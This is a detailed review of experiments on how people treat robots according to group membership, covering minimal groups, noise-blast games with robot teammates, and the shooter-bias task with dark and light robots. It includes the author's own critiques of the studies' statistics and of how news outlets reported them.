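The German students who preferred Armin to Arman may have been loyal to their own country, or they may have thought better of German engineers than of Turkish ones. Researchers can rule out the second explanation by inventing the groups, because participants have no prior opinion of a new group's engineers.

*Minimal group* (Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on arbitrary groups with 45 people and NAO, the small humanoid robot that Häring and colleagues later used in their card game. NAO was assigned to the participant's own group for some people and to the other group for the rest. The groups were defined by colour, according to *The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019). Participants who shared a group with NAO rated it more positively and anthropomorphized it more. *When a robot's group membership matters*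 (Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013) reports the same experiment as a journal article, so the two papers count as one result.

In the algebra for Armin and Arman, invented groups should reduce to zero s, the part due to beliefs about the two countries. That leaves only g, the effect of sharing a group with the robot. But g may partly reflect similarity, since sharing a colour with the robot is also a trivial way of being like it. The British experiments with coin tosses suggest that people favour a match even when nobody has mentioned groups.

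Kuchenbrandt and colleagues measured anthropomorphism with an implicit task. An implicit measure matters more with invented groups than with nationalities, because someone who has just joined a robot's colour group can easily guess that the experimenter expects favouritism. However, the task may measure liking as well as humanlikeness. If people respond faster to any pleasant word after seeing a robot they like, and most of the words for human qualities are pleasant, then a well-liked robot will score as more human. Including unpleasant human qualities, such as jealousy, would help separate liking from humanlikeness.

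Participants who shared a group with NAO were also more willing to interact with robots in general, which is evidence about acceptance rather than mind perception. This wider effect is a little odd if group membership was the cause, because other robots did not belong to the participant's group. Perhaps people treated NAO as a representative of robots, or perhaps being grouped with it made them more comfortable with the idea of interacting with robots.

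### Mind and humanlikeness

The card game with MAIK, the German robot, and MALIK, the Egyptian one, also grouped the robots arbitrarily, because chance decided which was the participant's partner and which was the opponent. Participants noticed the grouping. On a seven-point scale, they rated MAIK 3.67 as a team partner when it was on their side and 1.40 when it was not. MALIK's ratings were 3.20 and 1.94.

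Häring and colleagues crossed nationality with the task because of the contact hypothesis, which holds that cooperating with members of an outgroup improves people's opinion of them. They therefore expected participants to think better of the Egyptian robot after playing on its side. This prediction failed for both competence and mind. Despite the small sample, the mind result suggests that a robot can join someone's team without seeming to have much more of a mind. The published statistics imply that being a partner raised a robot's mind score by at most about a quarter of a point (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), although averages of around 2 left plenty of room for a larger increase.

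The combination of nationality and role did affect how people experienced the game. Those who played with the Egyptian robot against the German one found the game harder than those who played with the German robot against the Egyptian one (2.15 vs. 1.28, p = .03), though not significantly more stressful. Häring and colleagues had predicted this because people expect to cooperate with their own group and compete with others.

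Steain and colleagues gave people an ingroup and an outgroup robot at the same time. First-year psychology students at Western Sydney University sat between two identical NAO robots. The experimenter introduced one as Psyc Bot, with an algorithm made by cognitive psychologists at the students' own university, and the other as Eng Bot, with an algorithm made by engineers at the University of Cape Town. A hidden experimenter actually controlled both. The students played a computer version of the shell game, tracking an object hidden under one of three moving cups, and the robots offered their own answers.

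In the first experiment, with 18 students, the robots differed only in their labels. The students did not rate Psyc Bot as significantly more humanlike or more animate than Eng Bot. Of eight questionnaire scales, only intelligence favoured Psyc Bot, by 4.12 to 4.04 out of 5. The reported p-value of .034 corresponds to a one-tailed test, which covers only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about .07. If the eight scales were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in three.

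These groups were also far from arbitrary. The students heard that Psyc Bot's algorithm drew on knowledge of how human vision works, which sounds useful for following a cup. The label therefore suggested something about the robot's ability as well as its group, which invented groups are meant to avoid. Even so, the label made no detectable difference to how humanlike the robot seemed.

### Trust and seating distance

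People may treat an ingroup robot better without seeing more of a mind in it, and researchers have often studied behaviour instead of beliefs. In *The impact of intergroup bias on trust and approach behaviour*, Deligianis, Stanton and colleagues (2017) assigned people to a "robot" group or a "computer" group before they played a visual tracking game with a NAO robot as their partner. They predicted that the robot group would sit closer to NAO and accept its suggestions more often. Group membership affected where people sat, but not whether they accepted the suggestions.

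In a second experiment, Deligianis and colleagues put everyone in the robot group and varied how humanlike NAO's movements were. Movement similarly affected how closely people approached the robot but not how much they trusted its answers. Only the difficulty of the task affected trust. The distance result also has a simpler explanation than group loyalty. Steain and colleagues describe the groups as based on people's supposed suitability for working with a robot, so people who had just been told they were suited to it may have sat closer out of confidence.

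The students in Sydney behaved in much the same way. In the first experiment they sat an average of 136 cm from Psyc Bot and 150 cm from Eng Bot, though the difference was again significant only on a one-tailed test. When asked to pick one robot for a further task, 15 of the 18 chose Psyc Bot, the clearest sign of favouritism in the experiment. They also chose it in 33 of 45 cases when restarting the game after a break, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because 15 students made three choices each and the analysis treated all 45 as independent.

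When a robot disagreed with them, however, the students were no more likely to switch to Psyc Bot's answer than to Eng Bot's (p = .69). They changed their answer 54% of the time when both robots gave the same alternative, and never when the robots gave two different ones. Steain and colleagues call this a "majority rules" effect, though they had not planned to test for it. Two matching answers are a sensible reason to reconsider, so for trust at least, the students paid more attention to evidence than to the robots' group labels.

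### The black sheep effect

Ingroup favouritism has limits. People tend to judge a deviant ingroup member more harshly than an equally deviant outsider, but a good ingroup member more favourably than an equally good outsider, a pattern called the black sheep effect. Social identity theorists explain both tendencies by people's wish for their group to compare well with other groups, which leads them to praise members who help its image and distance themselves from those who damage it.

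If people regard a robot as a member of their own group, a poor performance should lower their opinion of it more than it would lower their opinion of an outgroup robot. General approval of anything with a familiar label would not produce this pattern, so looking for it is a stricter test of whether group psychology affects how people judge robots.

Steain and colleagues tested it in a second experiment with 72 students. The robots now took turns, so they could not outvote the student. Each robot was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. A warm robot leaned forward with open arms and looked at the student, while a cold one leaned back with crossed arms and looked away. A competent robot gave the right answer 90% of the time and an incompetent one 70%.

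Warmth made no difference to any measure, but competence did. When competence was low, students rated Psyc Bot below Eng Bot on humanlikeness, intelligence, trustworthiness, warmth and vision, though not on likeability. They also sat further from Psyc Bot. Steain and colleagues concluded that these results showed the black sheep effect.

The design does not clearly support this conclusion. In all four conditions, one robot was competent and the other was not, so a student with an incompetent Psyc Bot always had a competent Eng Bot to compare it with. Suppose students ignored the labels and gave any competent robot 3.5 for humanlikeness and any incompetent one 3.0. Psyc Bot would then score half a point higher than Eng Bot when it was the competent robot and half a point lower when it was not. An analysis that divides students by Psyc Bot's competence would find a strong interaction between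 group and competence, even though no student had judged the ingroup robot by a different standard.

A proper test compares students who saw an incompetent Psyc Bot with those who saw an incompetent Eng Bot. The published seating distances allow a rough version of this test. Students sat 151 cm from the incompetent Psyc Bot and, based on the overall averages, about 144 cm from the incompetent Eng Bot. With a standard deviation of around 30 cm and 36 students in each group, the 7 cm difference could easily be due to chance.

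The other results give the black sheep account little support. Low competence significantly reduced trust only in the outgroup robot, which is roughly the opposite of the prediction. Neither warmth nor competence affected which robot students chose. Steain and colleagues also point out that students never learned which individual answers were right, so the students may have noticed only that an incompetent robot disagreed with them more often. The researchers also did not check whether students felt attached to their university or discipline.

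Averaged over all conditions, which balances competence between the two robots, students rated Psyc Bot slightly more humanlike than Eng Bot, 3.38 to 3.25 out of 5 (p = .024). This is the most relevant result for mind attribution, though it gets little emphasis in the paper. The gap is about 16% of a standard deviation, almost the same as the effect of nationality on mind ratings in the card game. But the humanlikeness questionnaire includes how natural a robot looks and how smoothly it moves, and only one of its five items, whether the robot seems conscious, is directly about mind. Unlike the ratings, the average seating distances in the second experiment favored Eng Bot, which students sat about 10 cm closer to. Students in the first experiment had sat 14 cm closer to Psyc Bot.

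### What samples of this size can establish

Reversals like this are common when samples are small. For each experiment, the table gives the smallest difference that would be statistically significant in a two-tailed test at the 5% level, and the chance of a significant result if the true effect were d = 0.3.

| Experiment | Participants | Who judged the two kinds of robot | Smallest significant d | Chance of detecting d = 0.3 |
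|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuchenbrandt and colleagues | 45 | Different people | 0.60 | 17% |
| Häring and colleagues | 38 | The same people | 0.33 | 44% |
| Steain and colleagues, first | 18 | The same people | 0.50 | 22% |
| Steain and colleagues, second | 72 | The same people | 0.24 | 71% |

The first row assumes two groups of about equal size. In the other rows, d is calculated from the standard deviation of each person's differences, so it tends to be larger. The figures apply to simple comparisons between an ingroup and an outgroup robot. Tests of whether competence matters more for one robot than for the other need more participants.

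If the true effect of an arbitrary group were 0.3, any significant result in that direction from an experiment like the one with NAO would be at least twice that size. Researchers would need about 350 participants to detect an effect of 0.3 80% of the time. If the true effect were only 0.15, as the card game might suggest, they would need about 1,400. Having each person judge both robots requires far fewer participants but, as in the card game, makes the experiment's purpose easier to guess.

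The experiment with NAO is therefore reasonable evidence that an arbitrary label can make a robot seem more humanlike, though it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect. The agreement among its measures is weaker support than it appears, because all of them came from the same 45 people and general liking for the robot could have raised them all. Kuchenbrandt was an author of this experiment, the study of Armin and Arman, and the card game study, so the three positive results for mind or anthropomorphism are not fully independent. The experiments that found no effect on trust were also small and can't exclude a modest effect.

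The evidence is firmer that arbitrary teams change how people feel about robots. *Empathy and schadenfreude in human–robot teams* reports four experiments with 361 people in total. Participants felt more empathy for members of their own team and took more pleasure in the other team's misfortunes, to a similar degree whether the members were humans or robots. The bias was stronger in people who identified more with their team, as social identity theory predicts. But it did not consistently depend on whether the robot looked humanoid or mechanical. If people had felt for their robot teammates because they saw minds in them, a more humanlike robot would probably have produced a stronger bias.

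## Games between teams of humans and robots

Teammates in a contest share a group label and also win or lose together. In an experiment published in 2017, Marlena Fraune, Selma Šabanović and Eliot Smith tested whether people would hurt another person to spare a robot on their own team. The robots were Mugbots, which are less than a foot tall and look like an upside-down cup with eyes. Participants gave people on the other team louder blasts of supposedly painful noise than they gave robots on their own team. Fraune repeated the experiment in 2020 with 81 psychology students at New Mexico State University and varied how humanlike the robots were.

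### How the noise game worked

Four students at a time came to the laboratory and introduced themselves to one another. The experimenter split them at random into a red team and a blue team, each with two people and two robots, all wearing armbands in their team's colour. Each pair of students then went into the next room to meet its robots. Forty-five students met NAOs, which sat on a table and greeted them in English. The other 36 met iRobot Creates, wheeled discs with the same body as a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which sat on the floor and beeped. The experimenter told everyone that the robots heard much as people do and found loud noise about as unpleasant.

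The students then went to separate rooms and guessed the prices of items such as a couch or a watch. The team whose average guess was closer to the real price won the round, and one of its members chose how loud a blast each of the eight players would hear. The options ran from 80 to 135 decibels in steps of five, and a chart gave 120 as the threshold of pain. No two players could receive the same volume, so the chooser could not treat everyone alike.

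In reality, each student played alone. The computer simulated the other players, let the student's team win half the rounds and put the student in charge of the noise four times. It never played a blast above 100 decibels. The students filled in questionnaires about the other players while they still expected a final, even louder round.

The rule against equal volumes means that the noise measures whom people put first rather than how much they care. Suppose two students both use the eight quietest options. One puts the team first and the other puts humans first:

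| Players | Team first | Humans first |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on own team | 80 and 85 dB | 80 and 85 dB |
| Robots on own team | 90 and 95 dB | 100 and 105 dB |
| Humans on other team | 100 and 105 dB | 90 and 95 dB |
| Robots on other team | 110 and 115 dB | 110 and 115 dB |

Someone who cares only slightly more about the team than about whether a player is human could still produce the first column. A weak preference can therefore lead to a large difference in noise if the person applies it consistently.

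### The size of the team effect

On average, the students' behavior was closer to the pattern in the first column. They gave softer blasts to their own team than to the other team, and softer blasts to humans than to robots. The effect of team was much larger, explaining 59% of the variation left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis (partial η² = .589), compared with 18% for being human rather than a robot (partial η² = .181). The test statistics imply a d of about 1.2 for team and about 0.5 for being human, based on the standard deviation of the within-person differences.

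Robots on a student's own team also received softer blasts than humans on the other team (partial η² = .235, or a d of about 0.55). This is the most striking result, but it follows from the other two. Let G be the average extra noise for being on the other team, and H the average extra noise for being a robot. The difference between human opponents and robot teammates is then:

noise for human opponents − noise for robot teammates = G − H

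For the first hypothetical student, G is 20 decibels and H is 10, so human opponents hear blasts 10 decibels louder than robot teammates do. For the second, the values are swapped, so robot teammates hear the louder blasts. The result therefore means that team mattered more than humanity in this game, though people may still have favoured humans.

The preference for humans may itself be partly a group effect. Smith, Šabanović and Fraune (2021) argue in *Human–robot interaction through the lens of social psychological theories of intergroup behavior* that people tend to regard robots as an outgroup that might compete with them. If so, the students belonged to two groups at once, their team and humanity, and the game made the team far more prominent because armbands, points and noise all depended on team membership.

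The students' preference for robot teammates over human opponents was also narrower than their greater use of noise against the humans suggests. They felt more like part of a group with the robots than with the humans (4.49 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale), but they liked the two about equally (5.64 and 5.57) and found them about equally useful.

Some features of the procedure probably made the team effect larger. Students had met their own robots but not the other team's, so they were blasting unfamiliar robots rather than familiar ones. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI and to Re-establish Positive Group Dynamics* (2023) also points out that the players were in different rooms, and students might have chosen differently if they had to watch a human opponent flinch.

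The team effect seems reliable. Fraune reports that an earlier version of the game gave similar results whether a team of four contained one, two or three robots. Collins, Fraune and colleagues (2024), in *Ties That Bind*, repeated the game with students in Japan, who also favoured the humans and robots on their own team. Smaller effects from this line of research deserve more caution. Smith and colleagues list ten published studies with 1,635 participants in total, and twelve unpublished studies with 1,692 participants that had null or inconsistent results.

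### What a humanlike appearance changed

Students treated NAOs more like humans than they did iRobots. The noise they gave humans and robots differed less when the robots were NAOs, but the effect was small (partial η² = .052, p = .039). The same pattern appeared in how much they liked the players and how useful they found them.

Appearance did not detectably change the preference for robot teammates over human opponents. Even the iRobots, which were beeping discs, received softer blasts than the human opponents. The NAOs talked, had faces and sat near eye level, and the iRobots did not, so the experiment can't show which of these features narrowed the gap between robots and humans. Fraune combined appearance and behaviour deliberately, because a mismatch between them can make people less willing to accept a robot.

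### Perceived mind did not follow the noise

Students did not rate robot teammates higher on agency or experience than robots on the other team, which suggests that they did not spare their teammates because they saw more of a mind in them. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. For agency and experience, 4 stood for the average human. For pain, students rated how much they agreed that the player had felt pain from the noise.

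| Players | Agency | Experience | Pain from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teammates | 5.72 | 5.66 | 3.53 |
| Robot teammates | 4.22 | 3.67 | 3.68 |
| Human opponents | 5.54 | 5.46 | 3.25 |
| Robot opponents | 4.36 | 3.92 | 3.73 |

A player's team had no detectable effect on perceived agency (p = .81) or experience (p = .95). Whether the player was a human or a robot had a large effect on both (partial η² = .40 for agency and .44 for experience). The noise, by contrast, depended mainly on the player's team.

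Fraune writes that students saw robot teammates as more agentic and more capable of experience than human opponents, but in the published averages the human opponents scored higher, by 1.3 points for agency and 1.8 for experience. Fraune also writes that students rated humans and robots closer together in experience on their own team than on the other team. In the averages, the gap was larger on their own team, at 1.99 points compared with 1.54 (p = .035). If anything, students saw robot teammates as slightly less capable of experience than robot opponents.

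The robots' average ratings were close to the middle of the scale, so a lack of room on the scale can't explain the null result. The experiment was also large enough to detect a medium-sized effect. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of team on experience is roughly −0.2 to 0.2 in d, though this covers humans and robots together. Oddly, students rated robots slightly above the average human on agency. Perhaps they ignored the label on the midpoint, or were thinking of how well the players guessed prices.

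The pain ratings are harder to interpret. Students barely agreed that any human or robot had felt pain. The experimenter had told them that robots and humans disliked the noise about equally, so their answers may repeat what they had heard. But they gave robot teammates and robot opponents nearly the same pain score, so a belief about pain does not explain why they spared the teammates and not the opponents.

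Fraune did find a weak link between perceived mind and treatment when comparing students with one another. Those who saw more agency in their robot teammates gave them softer blasts (r = −.25), which accounts for about 6% of the variation in the noise. Usefulness correlated somewhat more strongly with the noise (r = −.33), and feeling like a group correlated about as strongly as agency (r = −.26). Fraune reports no significant correlation for experience, the dimension that people normally connect with whether it is wrong to hurt something. A robot that seems able to plan is also a more useful partner in a guessing game, so the link with agency may have little to do with concern for the robot.

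Collins and colleagues found that Japanese participants anthropomorphized the robots more than Americans did and treated them better. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so these two differences may be unrelated. Random assignment to teams is a better test of cause, and in Fraune's experiment it changed how participants treated the robots but not how they rated the robots' minds.

### Empathy and pleasure at an opponent's loss

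In *Empathy and schadenfreude in human–robot teams*, Dorina de Jong, Ruud Hortensius, Te-Yi Hsieh and Emily Cross measured participants' feelings about other players rather than their willingness to hurt them. The final samples of their four experiments total 298 people, not the 361 given in the abstract. The first experiment had no teams and the second had only human players, so the evidence about robots comes from 180 people. Of these, 87 played with Cozmo, a small entertainment robot that looks like a machine, and 93 played with NAO.

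Participants played online and had to respond as soon as a black square turned white. The team with the faster average over three attempts gained five points and the other lost two, and the fastest tenth of teams could earn a £20 bonus. As in Fraune's game, a computer simulated the other players and fixed the results. After each round, participants used sliders from 0 to 1 to rate how good and how bad each player's result made them feel. The researchers counted feeling good about a win or bad about a loss as empathy, and feeling good about another player's loss as schadenfreude.

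With only human players, participants rated how good they felt at 0.74 when a teammate won and 0.30 when the opponents won. They felt better about the opponents' losses (0.68) than about a teammate's (0.36). The experiments with robots showed the same pattern. Participants felt better about an opponent's loss than about their own by 0.35 when the opponent was human and by 0.34 when it was Cozmo. In the experiment with NAO, the difference was 0.42 for both human and robot opponents.

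This equality contrasts with Fraune's finding that people favour human teammates over robot ones. The methods may explain the difference. Fraune's students had to rank the players, so even a faint preference for humans would show up, whereas de Jong's participants could give everyone the same rating. De Jong's participants also saw the other players as animal avatars, which may have made it easy to forget which were robots.

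The researchers measured team identification by asking participants how much they valued, liked and felt connected to each team. Identification was linked to the bias whether the opponent was a robot or a human. The link was far stronger for feelings about opponents than for feelings about teammates, so loyalty in this game was expressed mostly as hostility to the other team. But the researchers did not manipulate identification, and adding it to their statistical models did not consistently improve the fit.

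More basically, the ratings don't distinguish empathy from self-interest, because participants always won when a teammate won or an opponent lost. Someone who cared only about the points would feel good about both outcomes, and would look both empathetic and spiteful. In the robot experiments, average ratings for teammates were all within about 0.06 of participants' ratings for themselves, as we would expect if participants cared only about the points. To separate empathy from self-interest, researchers would need outcomes that affect a teammate but not the participant, such as a private bonus for the robot.

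De Jong and colleagues also rotated the teams, so that each of the other three players was the participant's partner for ten rounds and an opponent for the rest. The same robot therefore changed sides within half an hour, and participants' feelings about its results depended on which side it was on at the time. It seems unlikely that each change of teams also changed their view of whether the robot could feel.

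The bias appeared both in participants who believed they were playing with robots and in those who thought the robots were really people. But an exploratory analysis suggests that this belief still mattered. Among participants who believed the players were robots, empathy and schadenfreude were weaker towards Cozmo and stronger towards NAO. This might mean that people respond more to a robot that looks as though it could have feelings. However, the planned comparison of the two robots found no consistent difference.

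### Kindness without a belief in feelings

Loyalty is enough to explain much of this behaviour. People can side with a robot because it is on their team, without believing that it feels anything. The University of Michigan's *Humans and robots* describes an experiment in which 114 people worked in 57 teams, each with two people and two robots, to move bottles of water. Participants who were led to identify with their robots and their team became emotionally attached to the robots, and their teams performed better. People also grow attached to cars and boats, so this attachment is weak evidence that participants thought the robots had minds.

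Reciprocity could matter too. Sandoval, Brandstetter and Bartneck (2016), in *The Measurement of the Negative Side of Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe it as apparently occurring between humans and robots as well as among humans. In Fraune's game, the simulated teammates gave softer blasts than the simulated opponents did, at about 0.85 times the volume, so students had a reason to treat their teammates more gently in return. But retaliation can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2017 experiment gave their own team softer blasts, at about 0.8 times the volume, before they had heard any noise from other players. Hearing the others' blasts did not change this difference. Participants may still have been reciprocating in advance if they expected their teammates to be kinder.

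People who want to win have another reason to treat the teams differently. Students chose the noise just before the next round, and some may have hoped that a loud blast would distract their opponents. They could have hoped this even of robot opponents, since the experimenter had said that the robots could hear. The students may then have been trying to help their team win rather than to spare its members' feelings.

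People can also resent a robot that beats them even when they don't see a mind in it. In a 2019 experiment, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had participants compete against a robot for money. The better the robot performed, the more competent participants found it and the less they liked it. According to Innovation Toronto's *People get discouraged by competent robots in competition*, most participants did not seem to anthropomorphize the robot, and one called its arm just a prop.

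Sympathy for a machine and the belief that it has feelings sometimes go together. In *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017), participants worked with either a robot or a computer that kept records for the group, while an actor treated it aggressively or neutrally. They noticed mistreatment of the robot but not of the computer, felt more sympathy for the robot and believed it was much more capable of emotion. But the experiment varied the kind of machine rather than its team. A robot's body could make people both more sympathetic and more inclined to believe it has feelings, without either reaction causing the other.

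A more direct test would keep the teams fixed and change what players believe about the robots. Researchers could tell half the participants in the noise game that the robots' microphones were off. If people spare robot teammates because they think the noise hurts the robots, these participants should stop sparing them. If they still give the louder blasts to human opponents, loyalty would be the better explanation.

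## Dark and light robots in the shooting task

The armbands in Fraune's noise game meant nothing once the game was over, but people bring stereotypes about skin colour to an experiment. In 2018, Bartneck and colleagues tested whether those stereotypes also affect how people react to robots. Their paper, *Robots and Racism*, adapts a video game in which players have less than a second to decide whether to shoot someone.

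### How the task works

The psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues developed the game after police officers in New York killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant, in February 1999. Diallo reached into his pocket when the officers ordered him not to move, and they fired 41 shots. In *The Police Officer’s Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) asked whether people are quicker to see a man as a threat when he is Black.

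The player sees one or more empty scenes, such as a park or a train station, and then a man appears in the last one. He is Black or white and holds either a gun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or phone. Players have to press one button to shoot armed men and another to spare unarmed ones. They gain 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, but lose 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. The man's race is irrelevant to the correct choice.

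In the first study, 40 students, nearly all of them white, had 850 milliseconds to respond. They shot armed Black men after an average of 544 milliseconds and armed white men after 554. When the man was unarmed, they took 634 milliseconds to spare him if he was Black and 623 if he was white. Psychologists call this pattern shooter bias, and a single number can express its size:

B = (unarmed Black − unarmed white) + (armed white − armed Black)

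Each term stands for an average response time. In this study, B was 11 + 10 = 21 milliseconds.

The students rarely made mistakes, so in a second study the researchers cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds. The bias then appeared in errors instead of speed. Participants shot about 16% of unarmed Black men and 12% of unarmed white men, and failed to shoot about 7% of armed Black men and 12% of armed white men. They distinguished guns from other objects equally well for both races (d′ was 2.48 for Black men and 2.47 for white men), but their criterion for shooting was lower for Black men, meaning they needed less certainty before they shot. The same distinction between ability and criterion arose with the doll faces.

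### Robots with human skin tones

Bartneck and colleagues kept some of Correll's pictures of men and added pictures of NAO, recoloured to match the skin of a Black woman and a white woman in a photograph. Bartneck told Ackerman (2018), in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, that the American participants in two online experiments were quicker to shoot armed Black targets than armed white ones, and quicker to spare unarmed white targets than unarmed Black ones, whether the targets were humans or robots. The researchers also analysed errors, but the claim of shooter bias in the paper's abstract is based on reaction times.

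The researchers also asked a separate group of people, who had not played the game, what race the robots were, because playing a police officer might have made participants think about race. According to The Next Web's *Scientists determine ‘shooter bias’ extends to black robots* (2018), only 11.3% of that group chose "does not apply" for the dark robot, and 7.5% for the light one.

These figures show that people can readily match a robot's colour to a race. They are weaker evidence that people think of robots as having a race unprompted, because offering a list of races implies that one of them is correct. In *Do robots have race?* (2019), Sparrow, a philosopher and co-author of the 2018 paper, suggests asking people to describe robots in their own words and noting whether they mention race. Sparrow argues that a robot has a race if people treat it as though it had one, since race is a social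 relation rather than a biological fact. On that view, how people behave towards a robot matters at least as much as the race they pick from a list.

### Did the experiment put race in participants' minds?

Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, objected that before the game, participants had classified the robots as Black or white and answered questions about their attitudes to Black and white Americans. Such questions can prime people, bringing a stereotype to mind so that it affects what they do next. The bias might therefore reflect how people respond to a dark robot just after being reminded of race, rather than how they normally respond.

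Bartneck told Ackerman that priming would affect direct questions about race, but that implicit measures such as reaction times avoid the problem because the game never mentions race. This reply is not very convincing, since priming can influence people without their noticing, and psychologists often use it for that reason. Correll and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which participants saw words associated with Black Americans too briefly to be aware of them, and then judged a person's ambiguous behaviour as more hostile.

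Ogunyale and colleagues also ran their own experiment, without questions about racial stereotypes. They showed 198 people videos of a small humanoid robot, the Darwin-Mini, acting out happiness or anger. About half saw a black model and half a white one. The two groups rated the happy gestures as almost equally intense (3.90 out of 5 for the black robot and 3.89 for the white one). They rated the black robot's anger slightly higher, at 4.17 compared with 4.01, but the difference was not significant (p = .10). The researchers concluded that without priming, people judge robots by what they do.

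The experiment can't support that conclusion, because it had no primed group for comparison. It also used a different task, and robots in plain black and white plastic rather than human skin tones. Someone might rate a gesture without thinking about race and still hesitate over a dark robot that may be holding a gun. Participants had also reported their own ethnicity before watching the videos, which could itself be a mild prime. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (2025), by He, Zhang and Barfield, cites an experiment in which drawing Black students' attention to their racial identity before a test lowered their scores.

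### Robots only, with the race questions last

Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, answered the objection with a new experiment, Experiment A, in which they asked about the robots' race only after the game. They also removed the pictures of humans, which addressed their own concern that players who had just seen Black and white men might have applied the same stereotypes to robots of the same colours.

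Later research suggests this was a sensible precaution. He, Zhang and Barfield had people choose a robot for various workplaces from a set that differed only in colour. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports that when the scene included a human worker, participants were nearly six times as likely to choose a robot that matched the worker's skin tone. They may simply have been matching colours, but the human in the scene still influenced their choice.

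Addison and colleagues recruited 113 Americans online and excluded those who got fewer than 80% of their decisions right, which left 106. Each person made 128 decisions in two blocks of 64, with 850 milliseconds for each decision. The robots held a gun, a remote control, a candy bar or a soda can. The interaction between the robot's colour and the object it held was significant for reaction times, F(1, 105) = 7.428, p = .008, so the bias remained without the earlier questions or the human targets. The table compares the average reaction times in milliseconds with those from Correll's first study.

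| Targets | Armed, dark | Armed, light | Unarmed, dark | Unarmed, light | Bias (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Correll's first study | 544 | 554 | 634 | 623 | 21 |
| Robots, first block | 581 | 582 | 638 | 633 | 6 |
| Robots, second block | 581 | 580 | 627 | 619 | 7 |

With robots, almost all of the bias arose because participants took longer to spare unarmed dark robots than unarmed light ones. The delay was 5 milliseconds in the first block and 8 in the second, or about 1% of the response time. Participants shot armed dark and light robots equally quickly (p = .89). Bartneck had reported a year earlier that people were also faster to shoot armed dark robots.

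The bias was also about a third as large as the bias towards men in Correll's study. The test statistics imply a d of about 0.26 for robots and 0.74 for men, based on the standard deviation of participants' bias scores. But Correll tested a small group of students in a laboratory and Addison tested a wider range of adults online, so the difference between men and robots may not explain the whole gap. The estimate for robots is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 11 milliseconds.

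Experiment A answers most of the priming objection because the bias appeared without the stereotype questions or the human targets, though these might have made the original bias larger. One remaining possible prime is the demographic form participants filled in before the game, which appears to have asked about their race.

The objects could also have contributed. Correll balanced their colours by using silver and black versions of both the guns and the harmless objects. If the remote control was dark, it may have been harder to see in a dark robot's hand. Addison and colleagues suggest repeating the task with robots in colours that no human has, such as blue and green. If people hesitated over a dark blue robot but not a pale blue one, brightness would be a better explanation than race.

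### What news reports got wrong

Several news reports described the 2018 result as if participants had shot more dark robots than light ones. The Next Web wrote that people were more likely to shoot dark robots, and TheBlaze's *Humans are biased against robots of color* claimed people were twice as likely to. NZEDGE's *New Zealand Study Looks At Robot Racism* (2019), summarizing a CNN story, states that people shot unarmed black robots more often than unarmed white ones.

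The researchers' accounts do not support this. The abstract, Bartneck's interview with Ackerman and the announcement in Scoop's *Robots and racism research* all describe a difference in speed. In Experiment A, participants spared 91% of both dark and light unarmed robots in the first block. In the second, they spared 95% of the dark robots and 94% of the light ones. The interaction for accuracy was not significant (p = .74).

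Reporters may have confused the robot experiments with earlier work on human targets. In Correll's second study, participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men, although this difference was not significant when the analysis included six pictures that many players found confusing. That study's game had a much shorter time limit. With 850 milliseconds, people usually have time to correct a first impulse, so a bias is more likely to appear as a delay than as a mistaken shot.

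### Adding a brown robot

In Experiment B, Addison and colleagues added a third skin tone, taken from an Indian woman in the same photograph. They also used two other humanoid robots, InMoov and Robosapien, because they expected people to see InMoov as more humanlike than NAO and Robosapien as less so, but participants' ratings of how humanlike the three were did not differ significantly. The final sample was 312 Americans, each of whom saw only one type of robot in all three colours.

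This time the interaction between colour and object was not significant for either reaction time (p = .073) or accuracy (p = .62). According to the abstract, the new colour removed the bias entirely. The table shows average reaction times in milliseconds, with B calculated from the dark and light robots only.

| Robot | Armed: dark, brown, light | Unarmed: dark, brown, light | Bias (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
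| InMoov | 558, 552, 548 | 600, 595, 600 | −10 |
| NAO | 561, 559, 562 | 612, 613, 615 | −2 |
| Robosapien | 538, 541, 536 | 595, 583, 586 | 7 |

Averaged over the three robots, B is about −2 milliseconds, slightly in the opposite direction from a shooter bias. The near-significant interaction (p = .073) comes mostly from the brown robots, which participants were somewhat quicker to spare, so it is not a shooter bias that just missed significance.

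However, Addison and colleagues report in a footnote that participants took significantly longer to spare an unarmed dark Robosapien than a light or brown one, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between dark and light was 9 milliseconds, slightly more than in either block of Experiment A. This result conflicts with the paper's later statement that the bias disappeared for every type of robot.

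NAO offers the best comparison because it appeared in both experiments. But only about a third of the participants in Experiment B saw it, and each made 10 decisions for every combination of colour and object, compared with 32 in Experiment A. If responses varied as much between decisions as they did in Experiment A, the margin of error for NAO in Experiment B could be 8 or 9 milliseconds either way. A bias as large as the one in Experiment A would be at the edge of that margin, and a bias half that size would be well within it.

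If the bias really did shrink, the brown robot is only one possible reason, because Experiment B also had new photographs, fewer backgrounds, a shorter game and participants who were on average nine years younger. Addison and colleagues argue that the shorter game was not the reason, since the bias was similar in both blocks of the first experiment, but they did not test the other changes. A direct test would randomly assign people to play the same game with or without the brown robot.

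The researchers suggest that a wider range of colours weakens the division between dark and light. Yogeeswaran gave several versions of this explanation in the podcast with Bartneck. People may compare each robot with the others, so adding a third group changes what the darkest robot brings to mind. They may also notice so much variety that they stop relying on groups. Or the brown robot may have reminded people of several ethnic groups at once, with conflicting stereotypes about violence.

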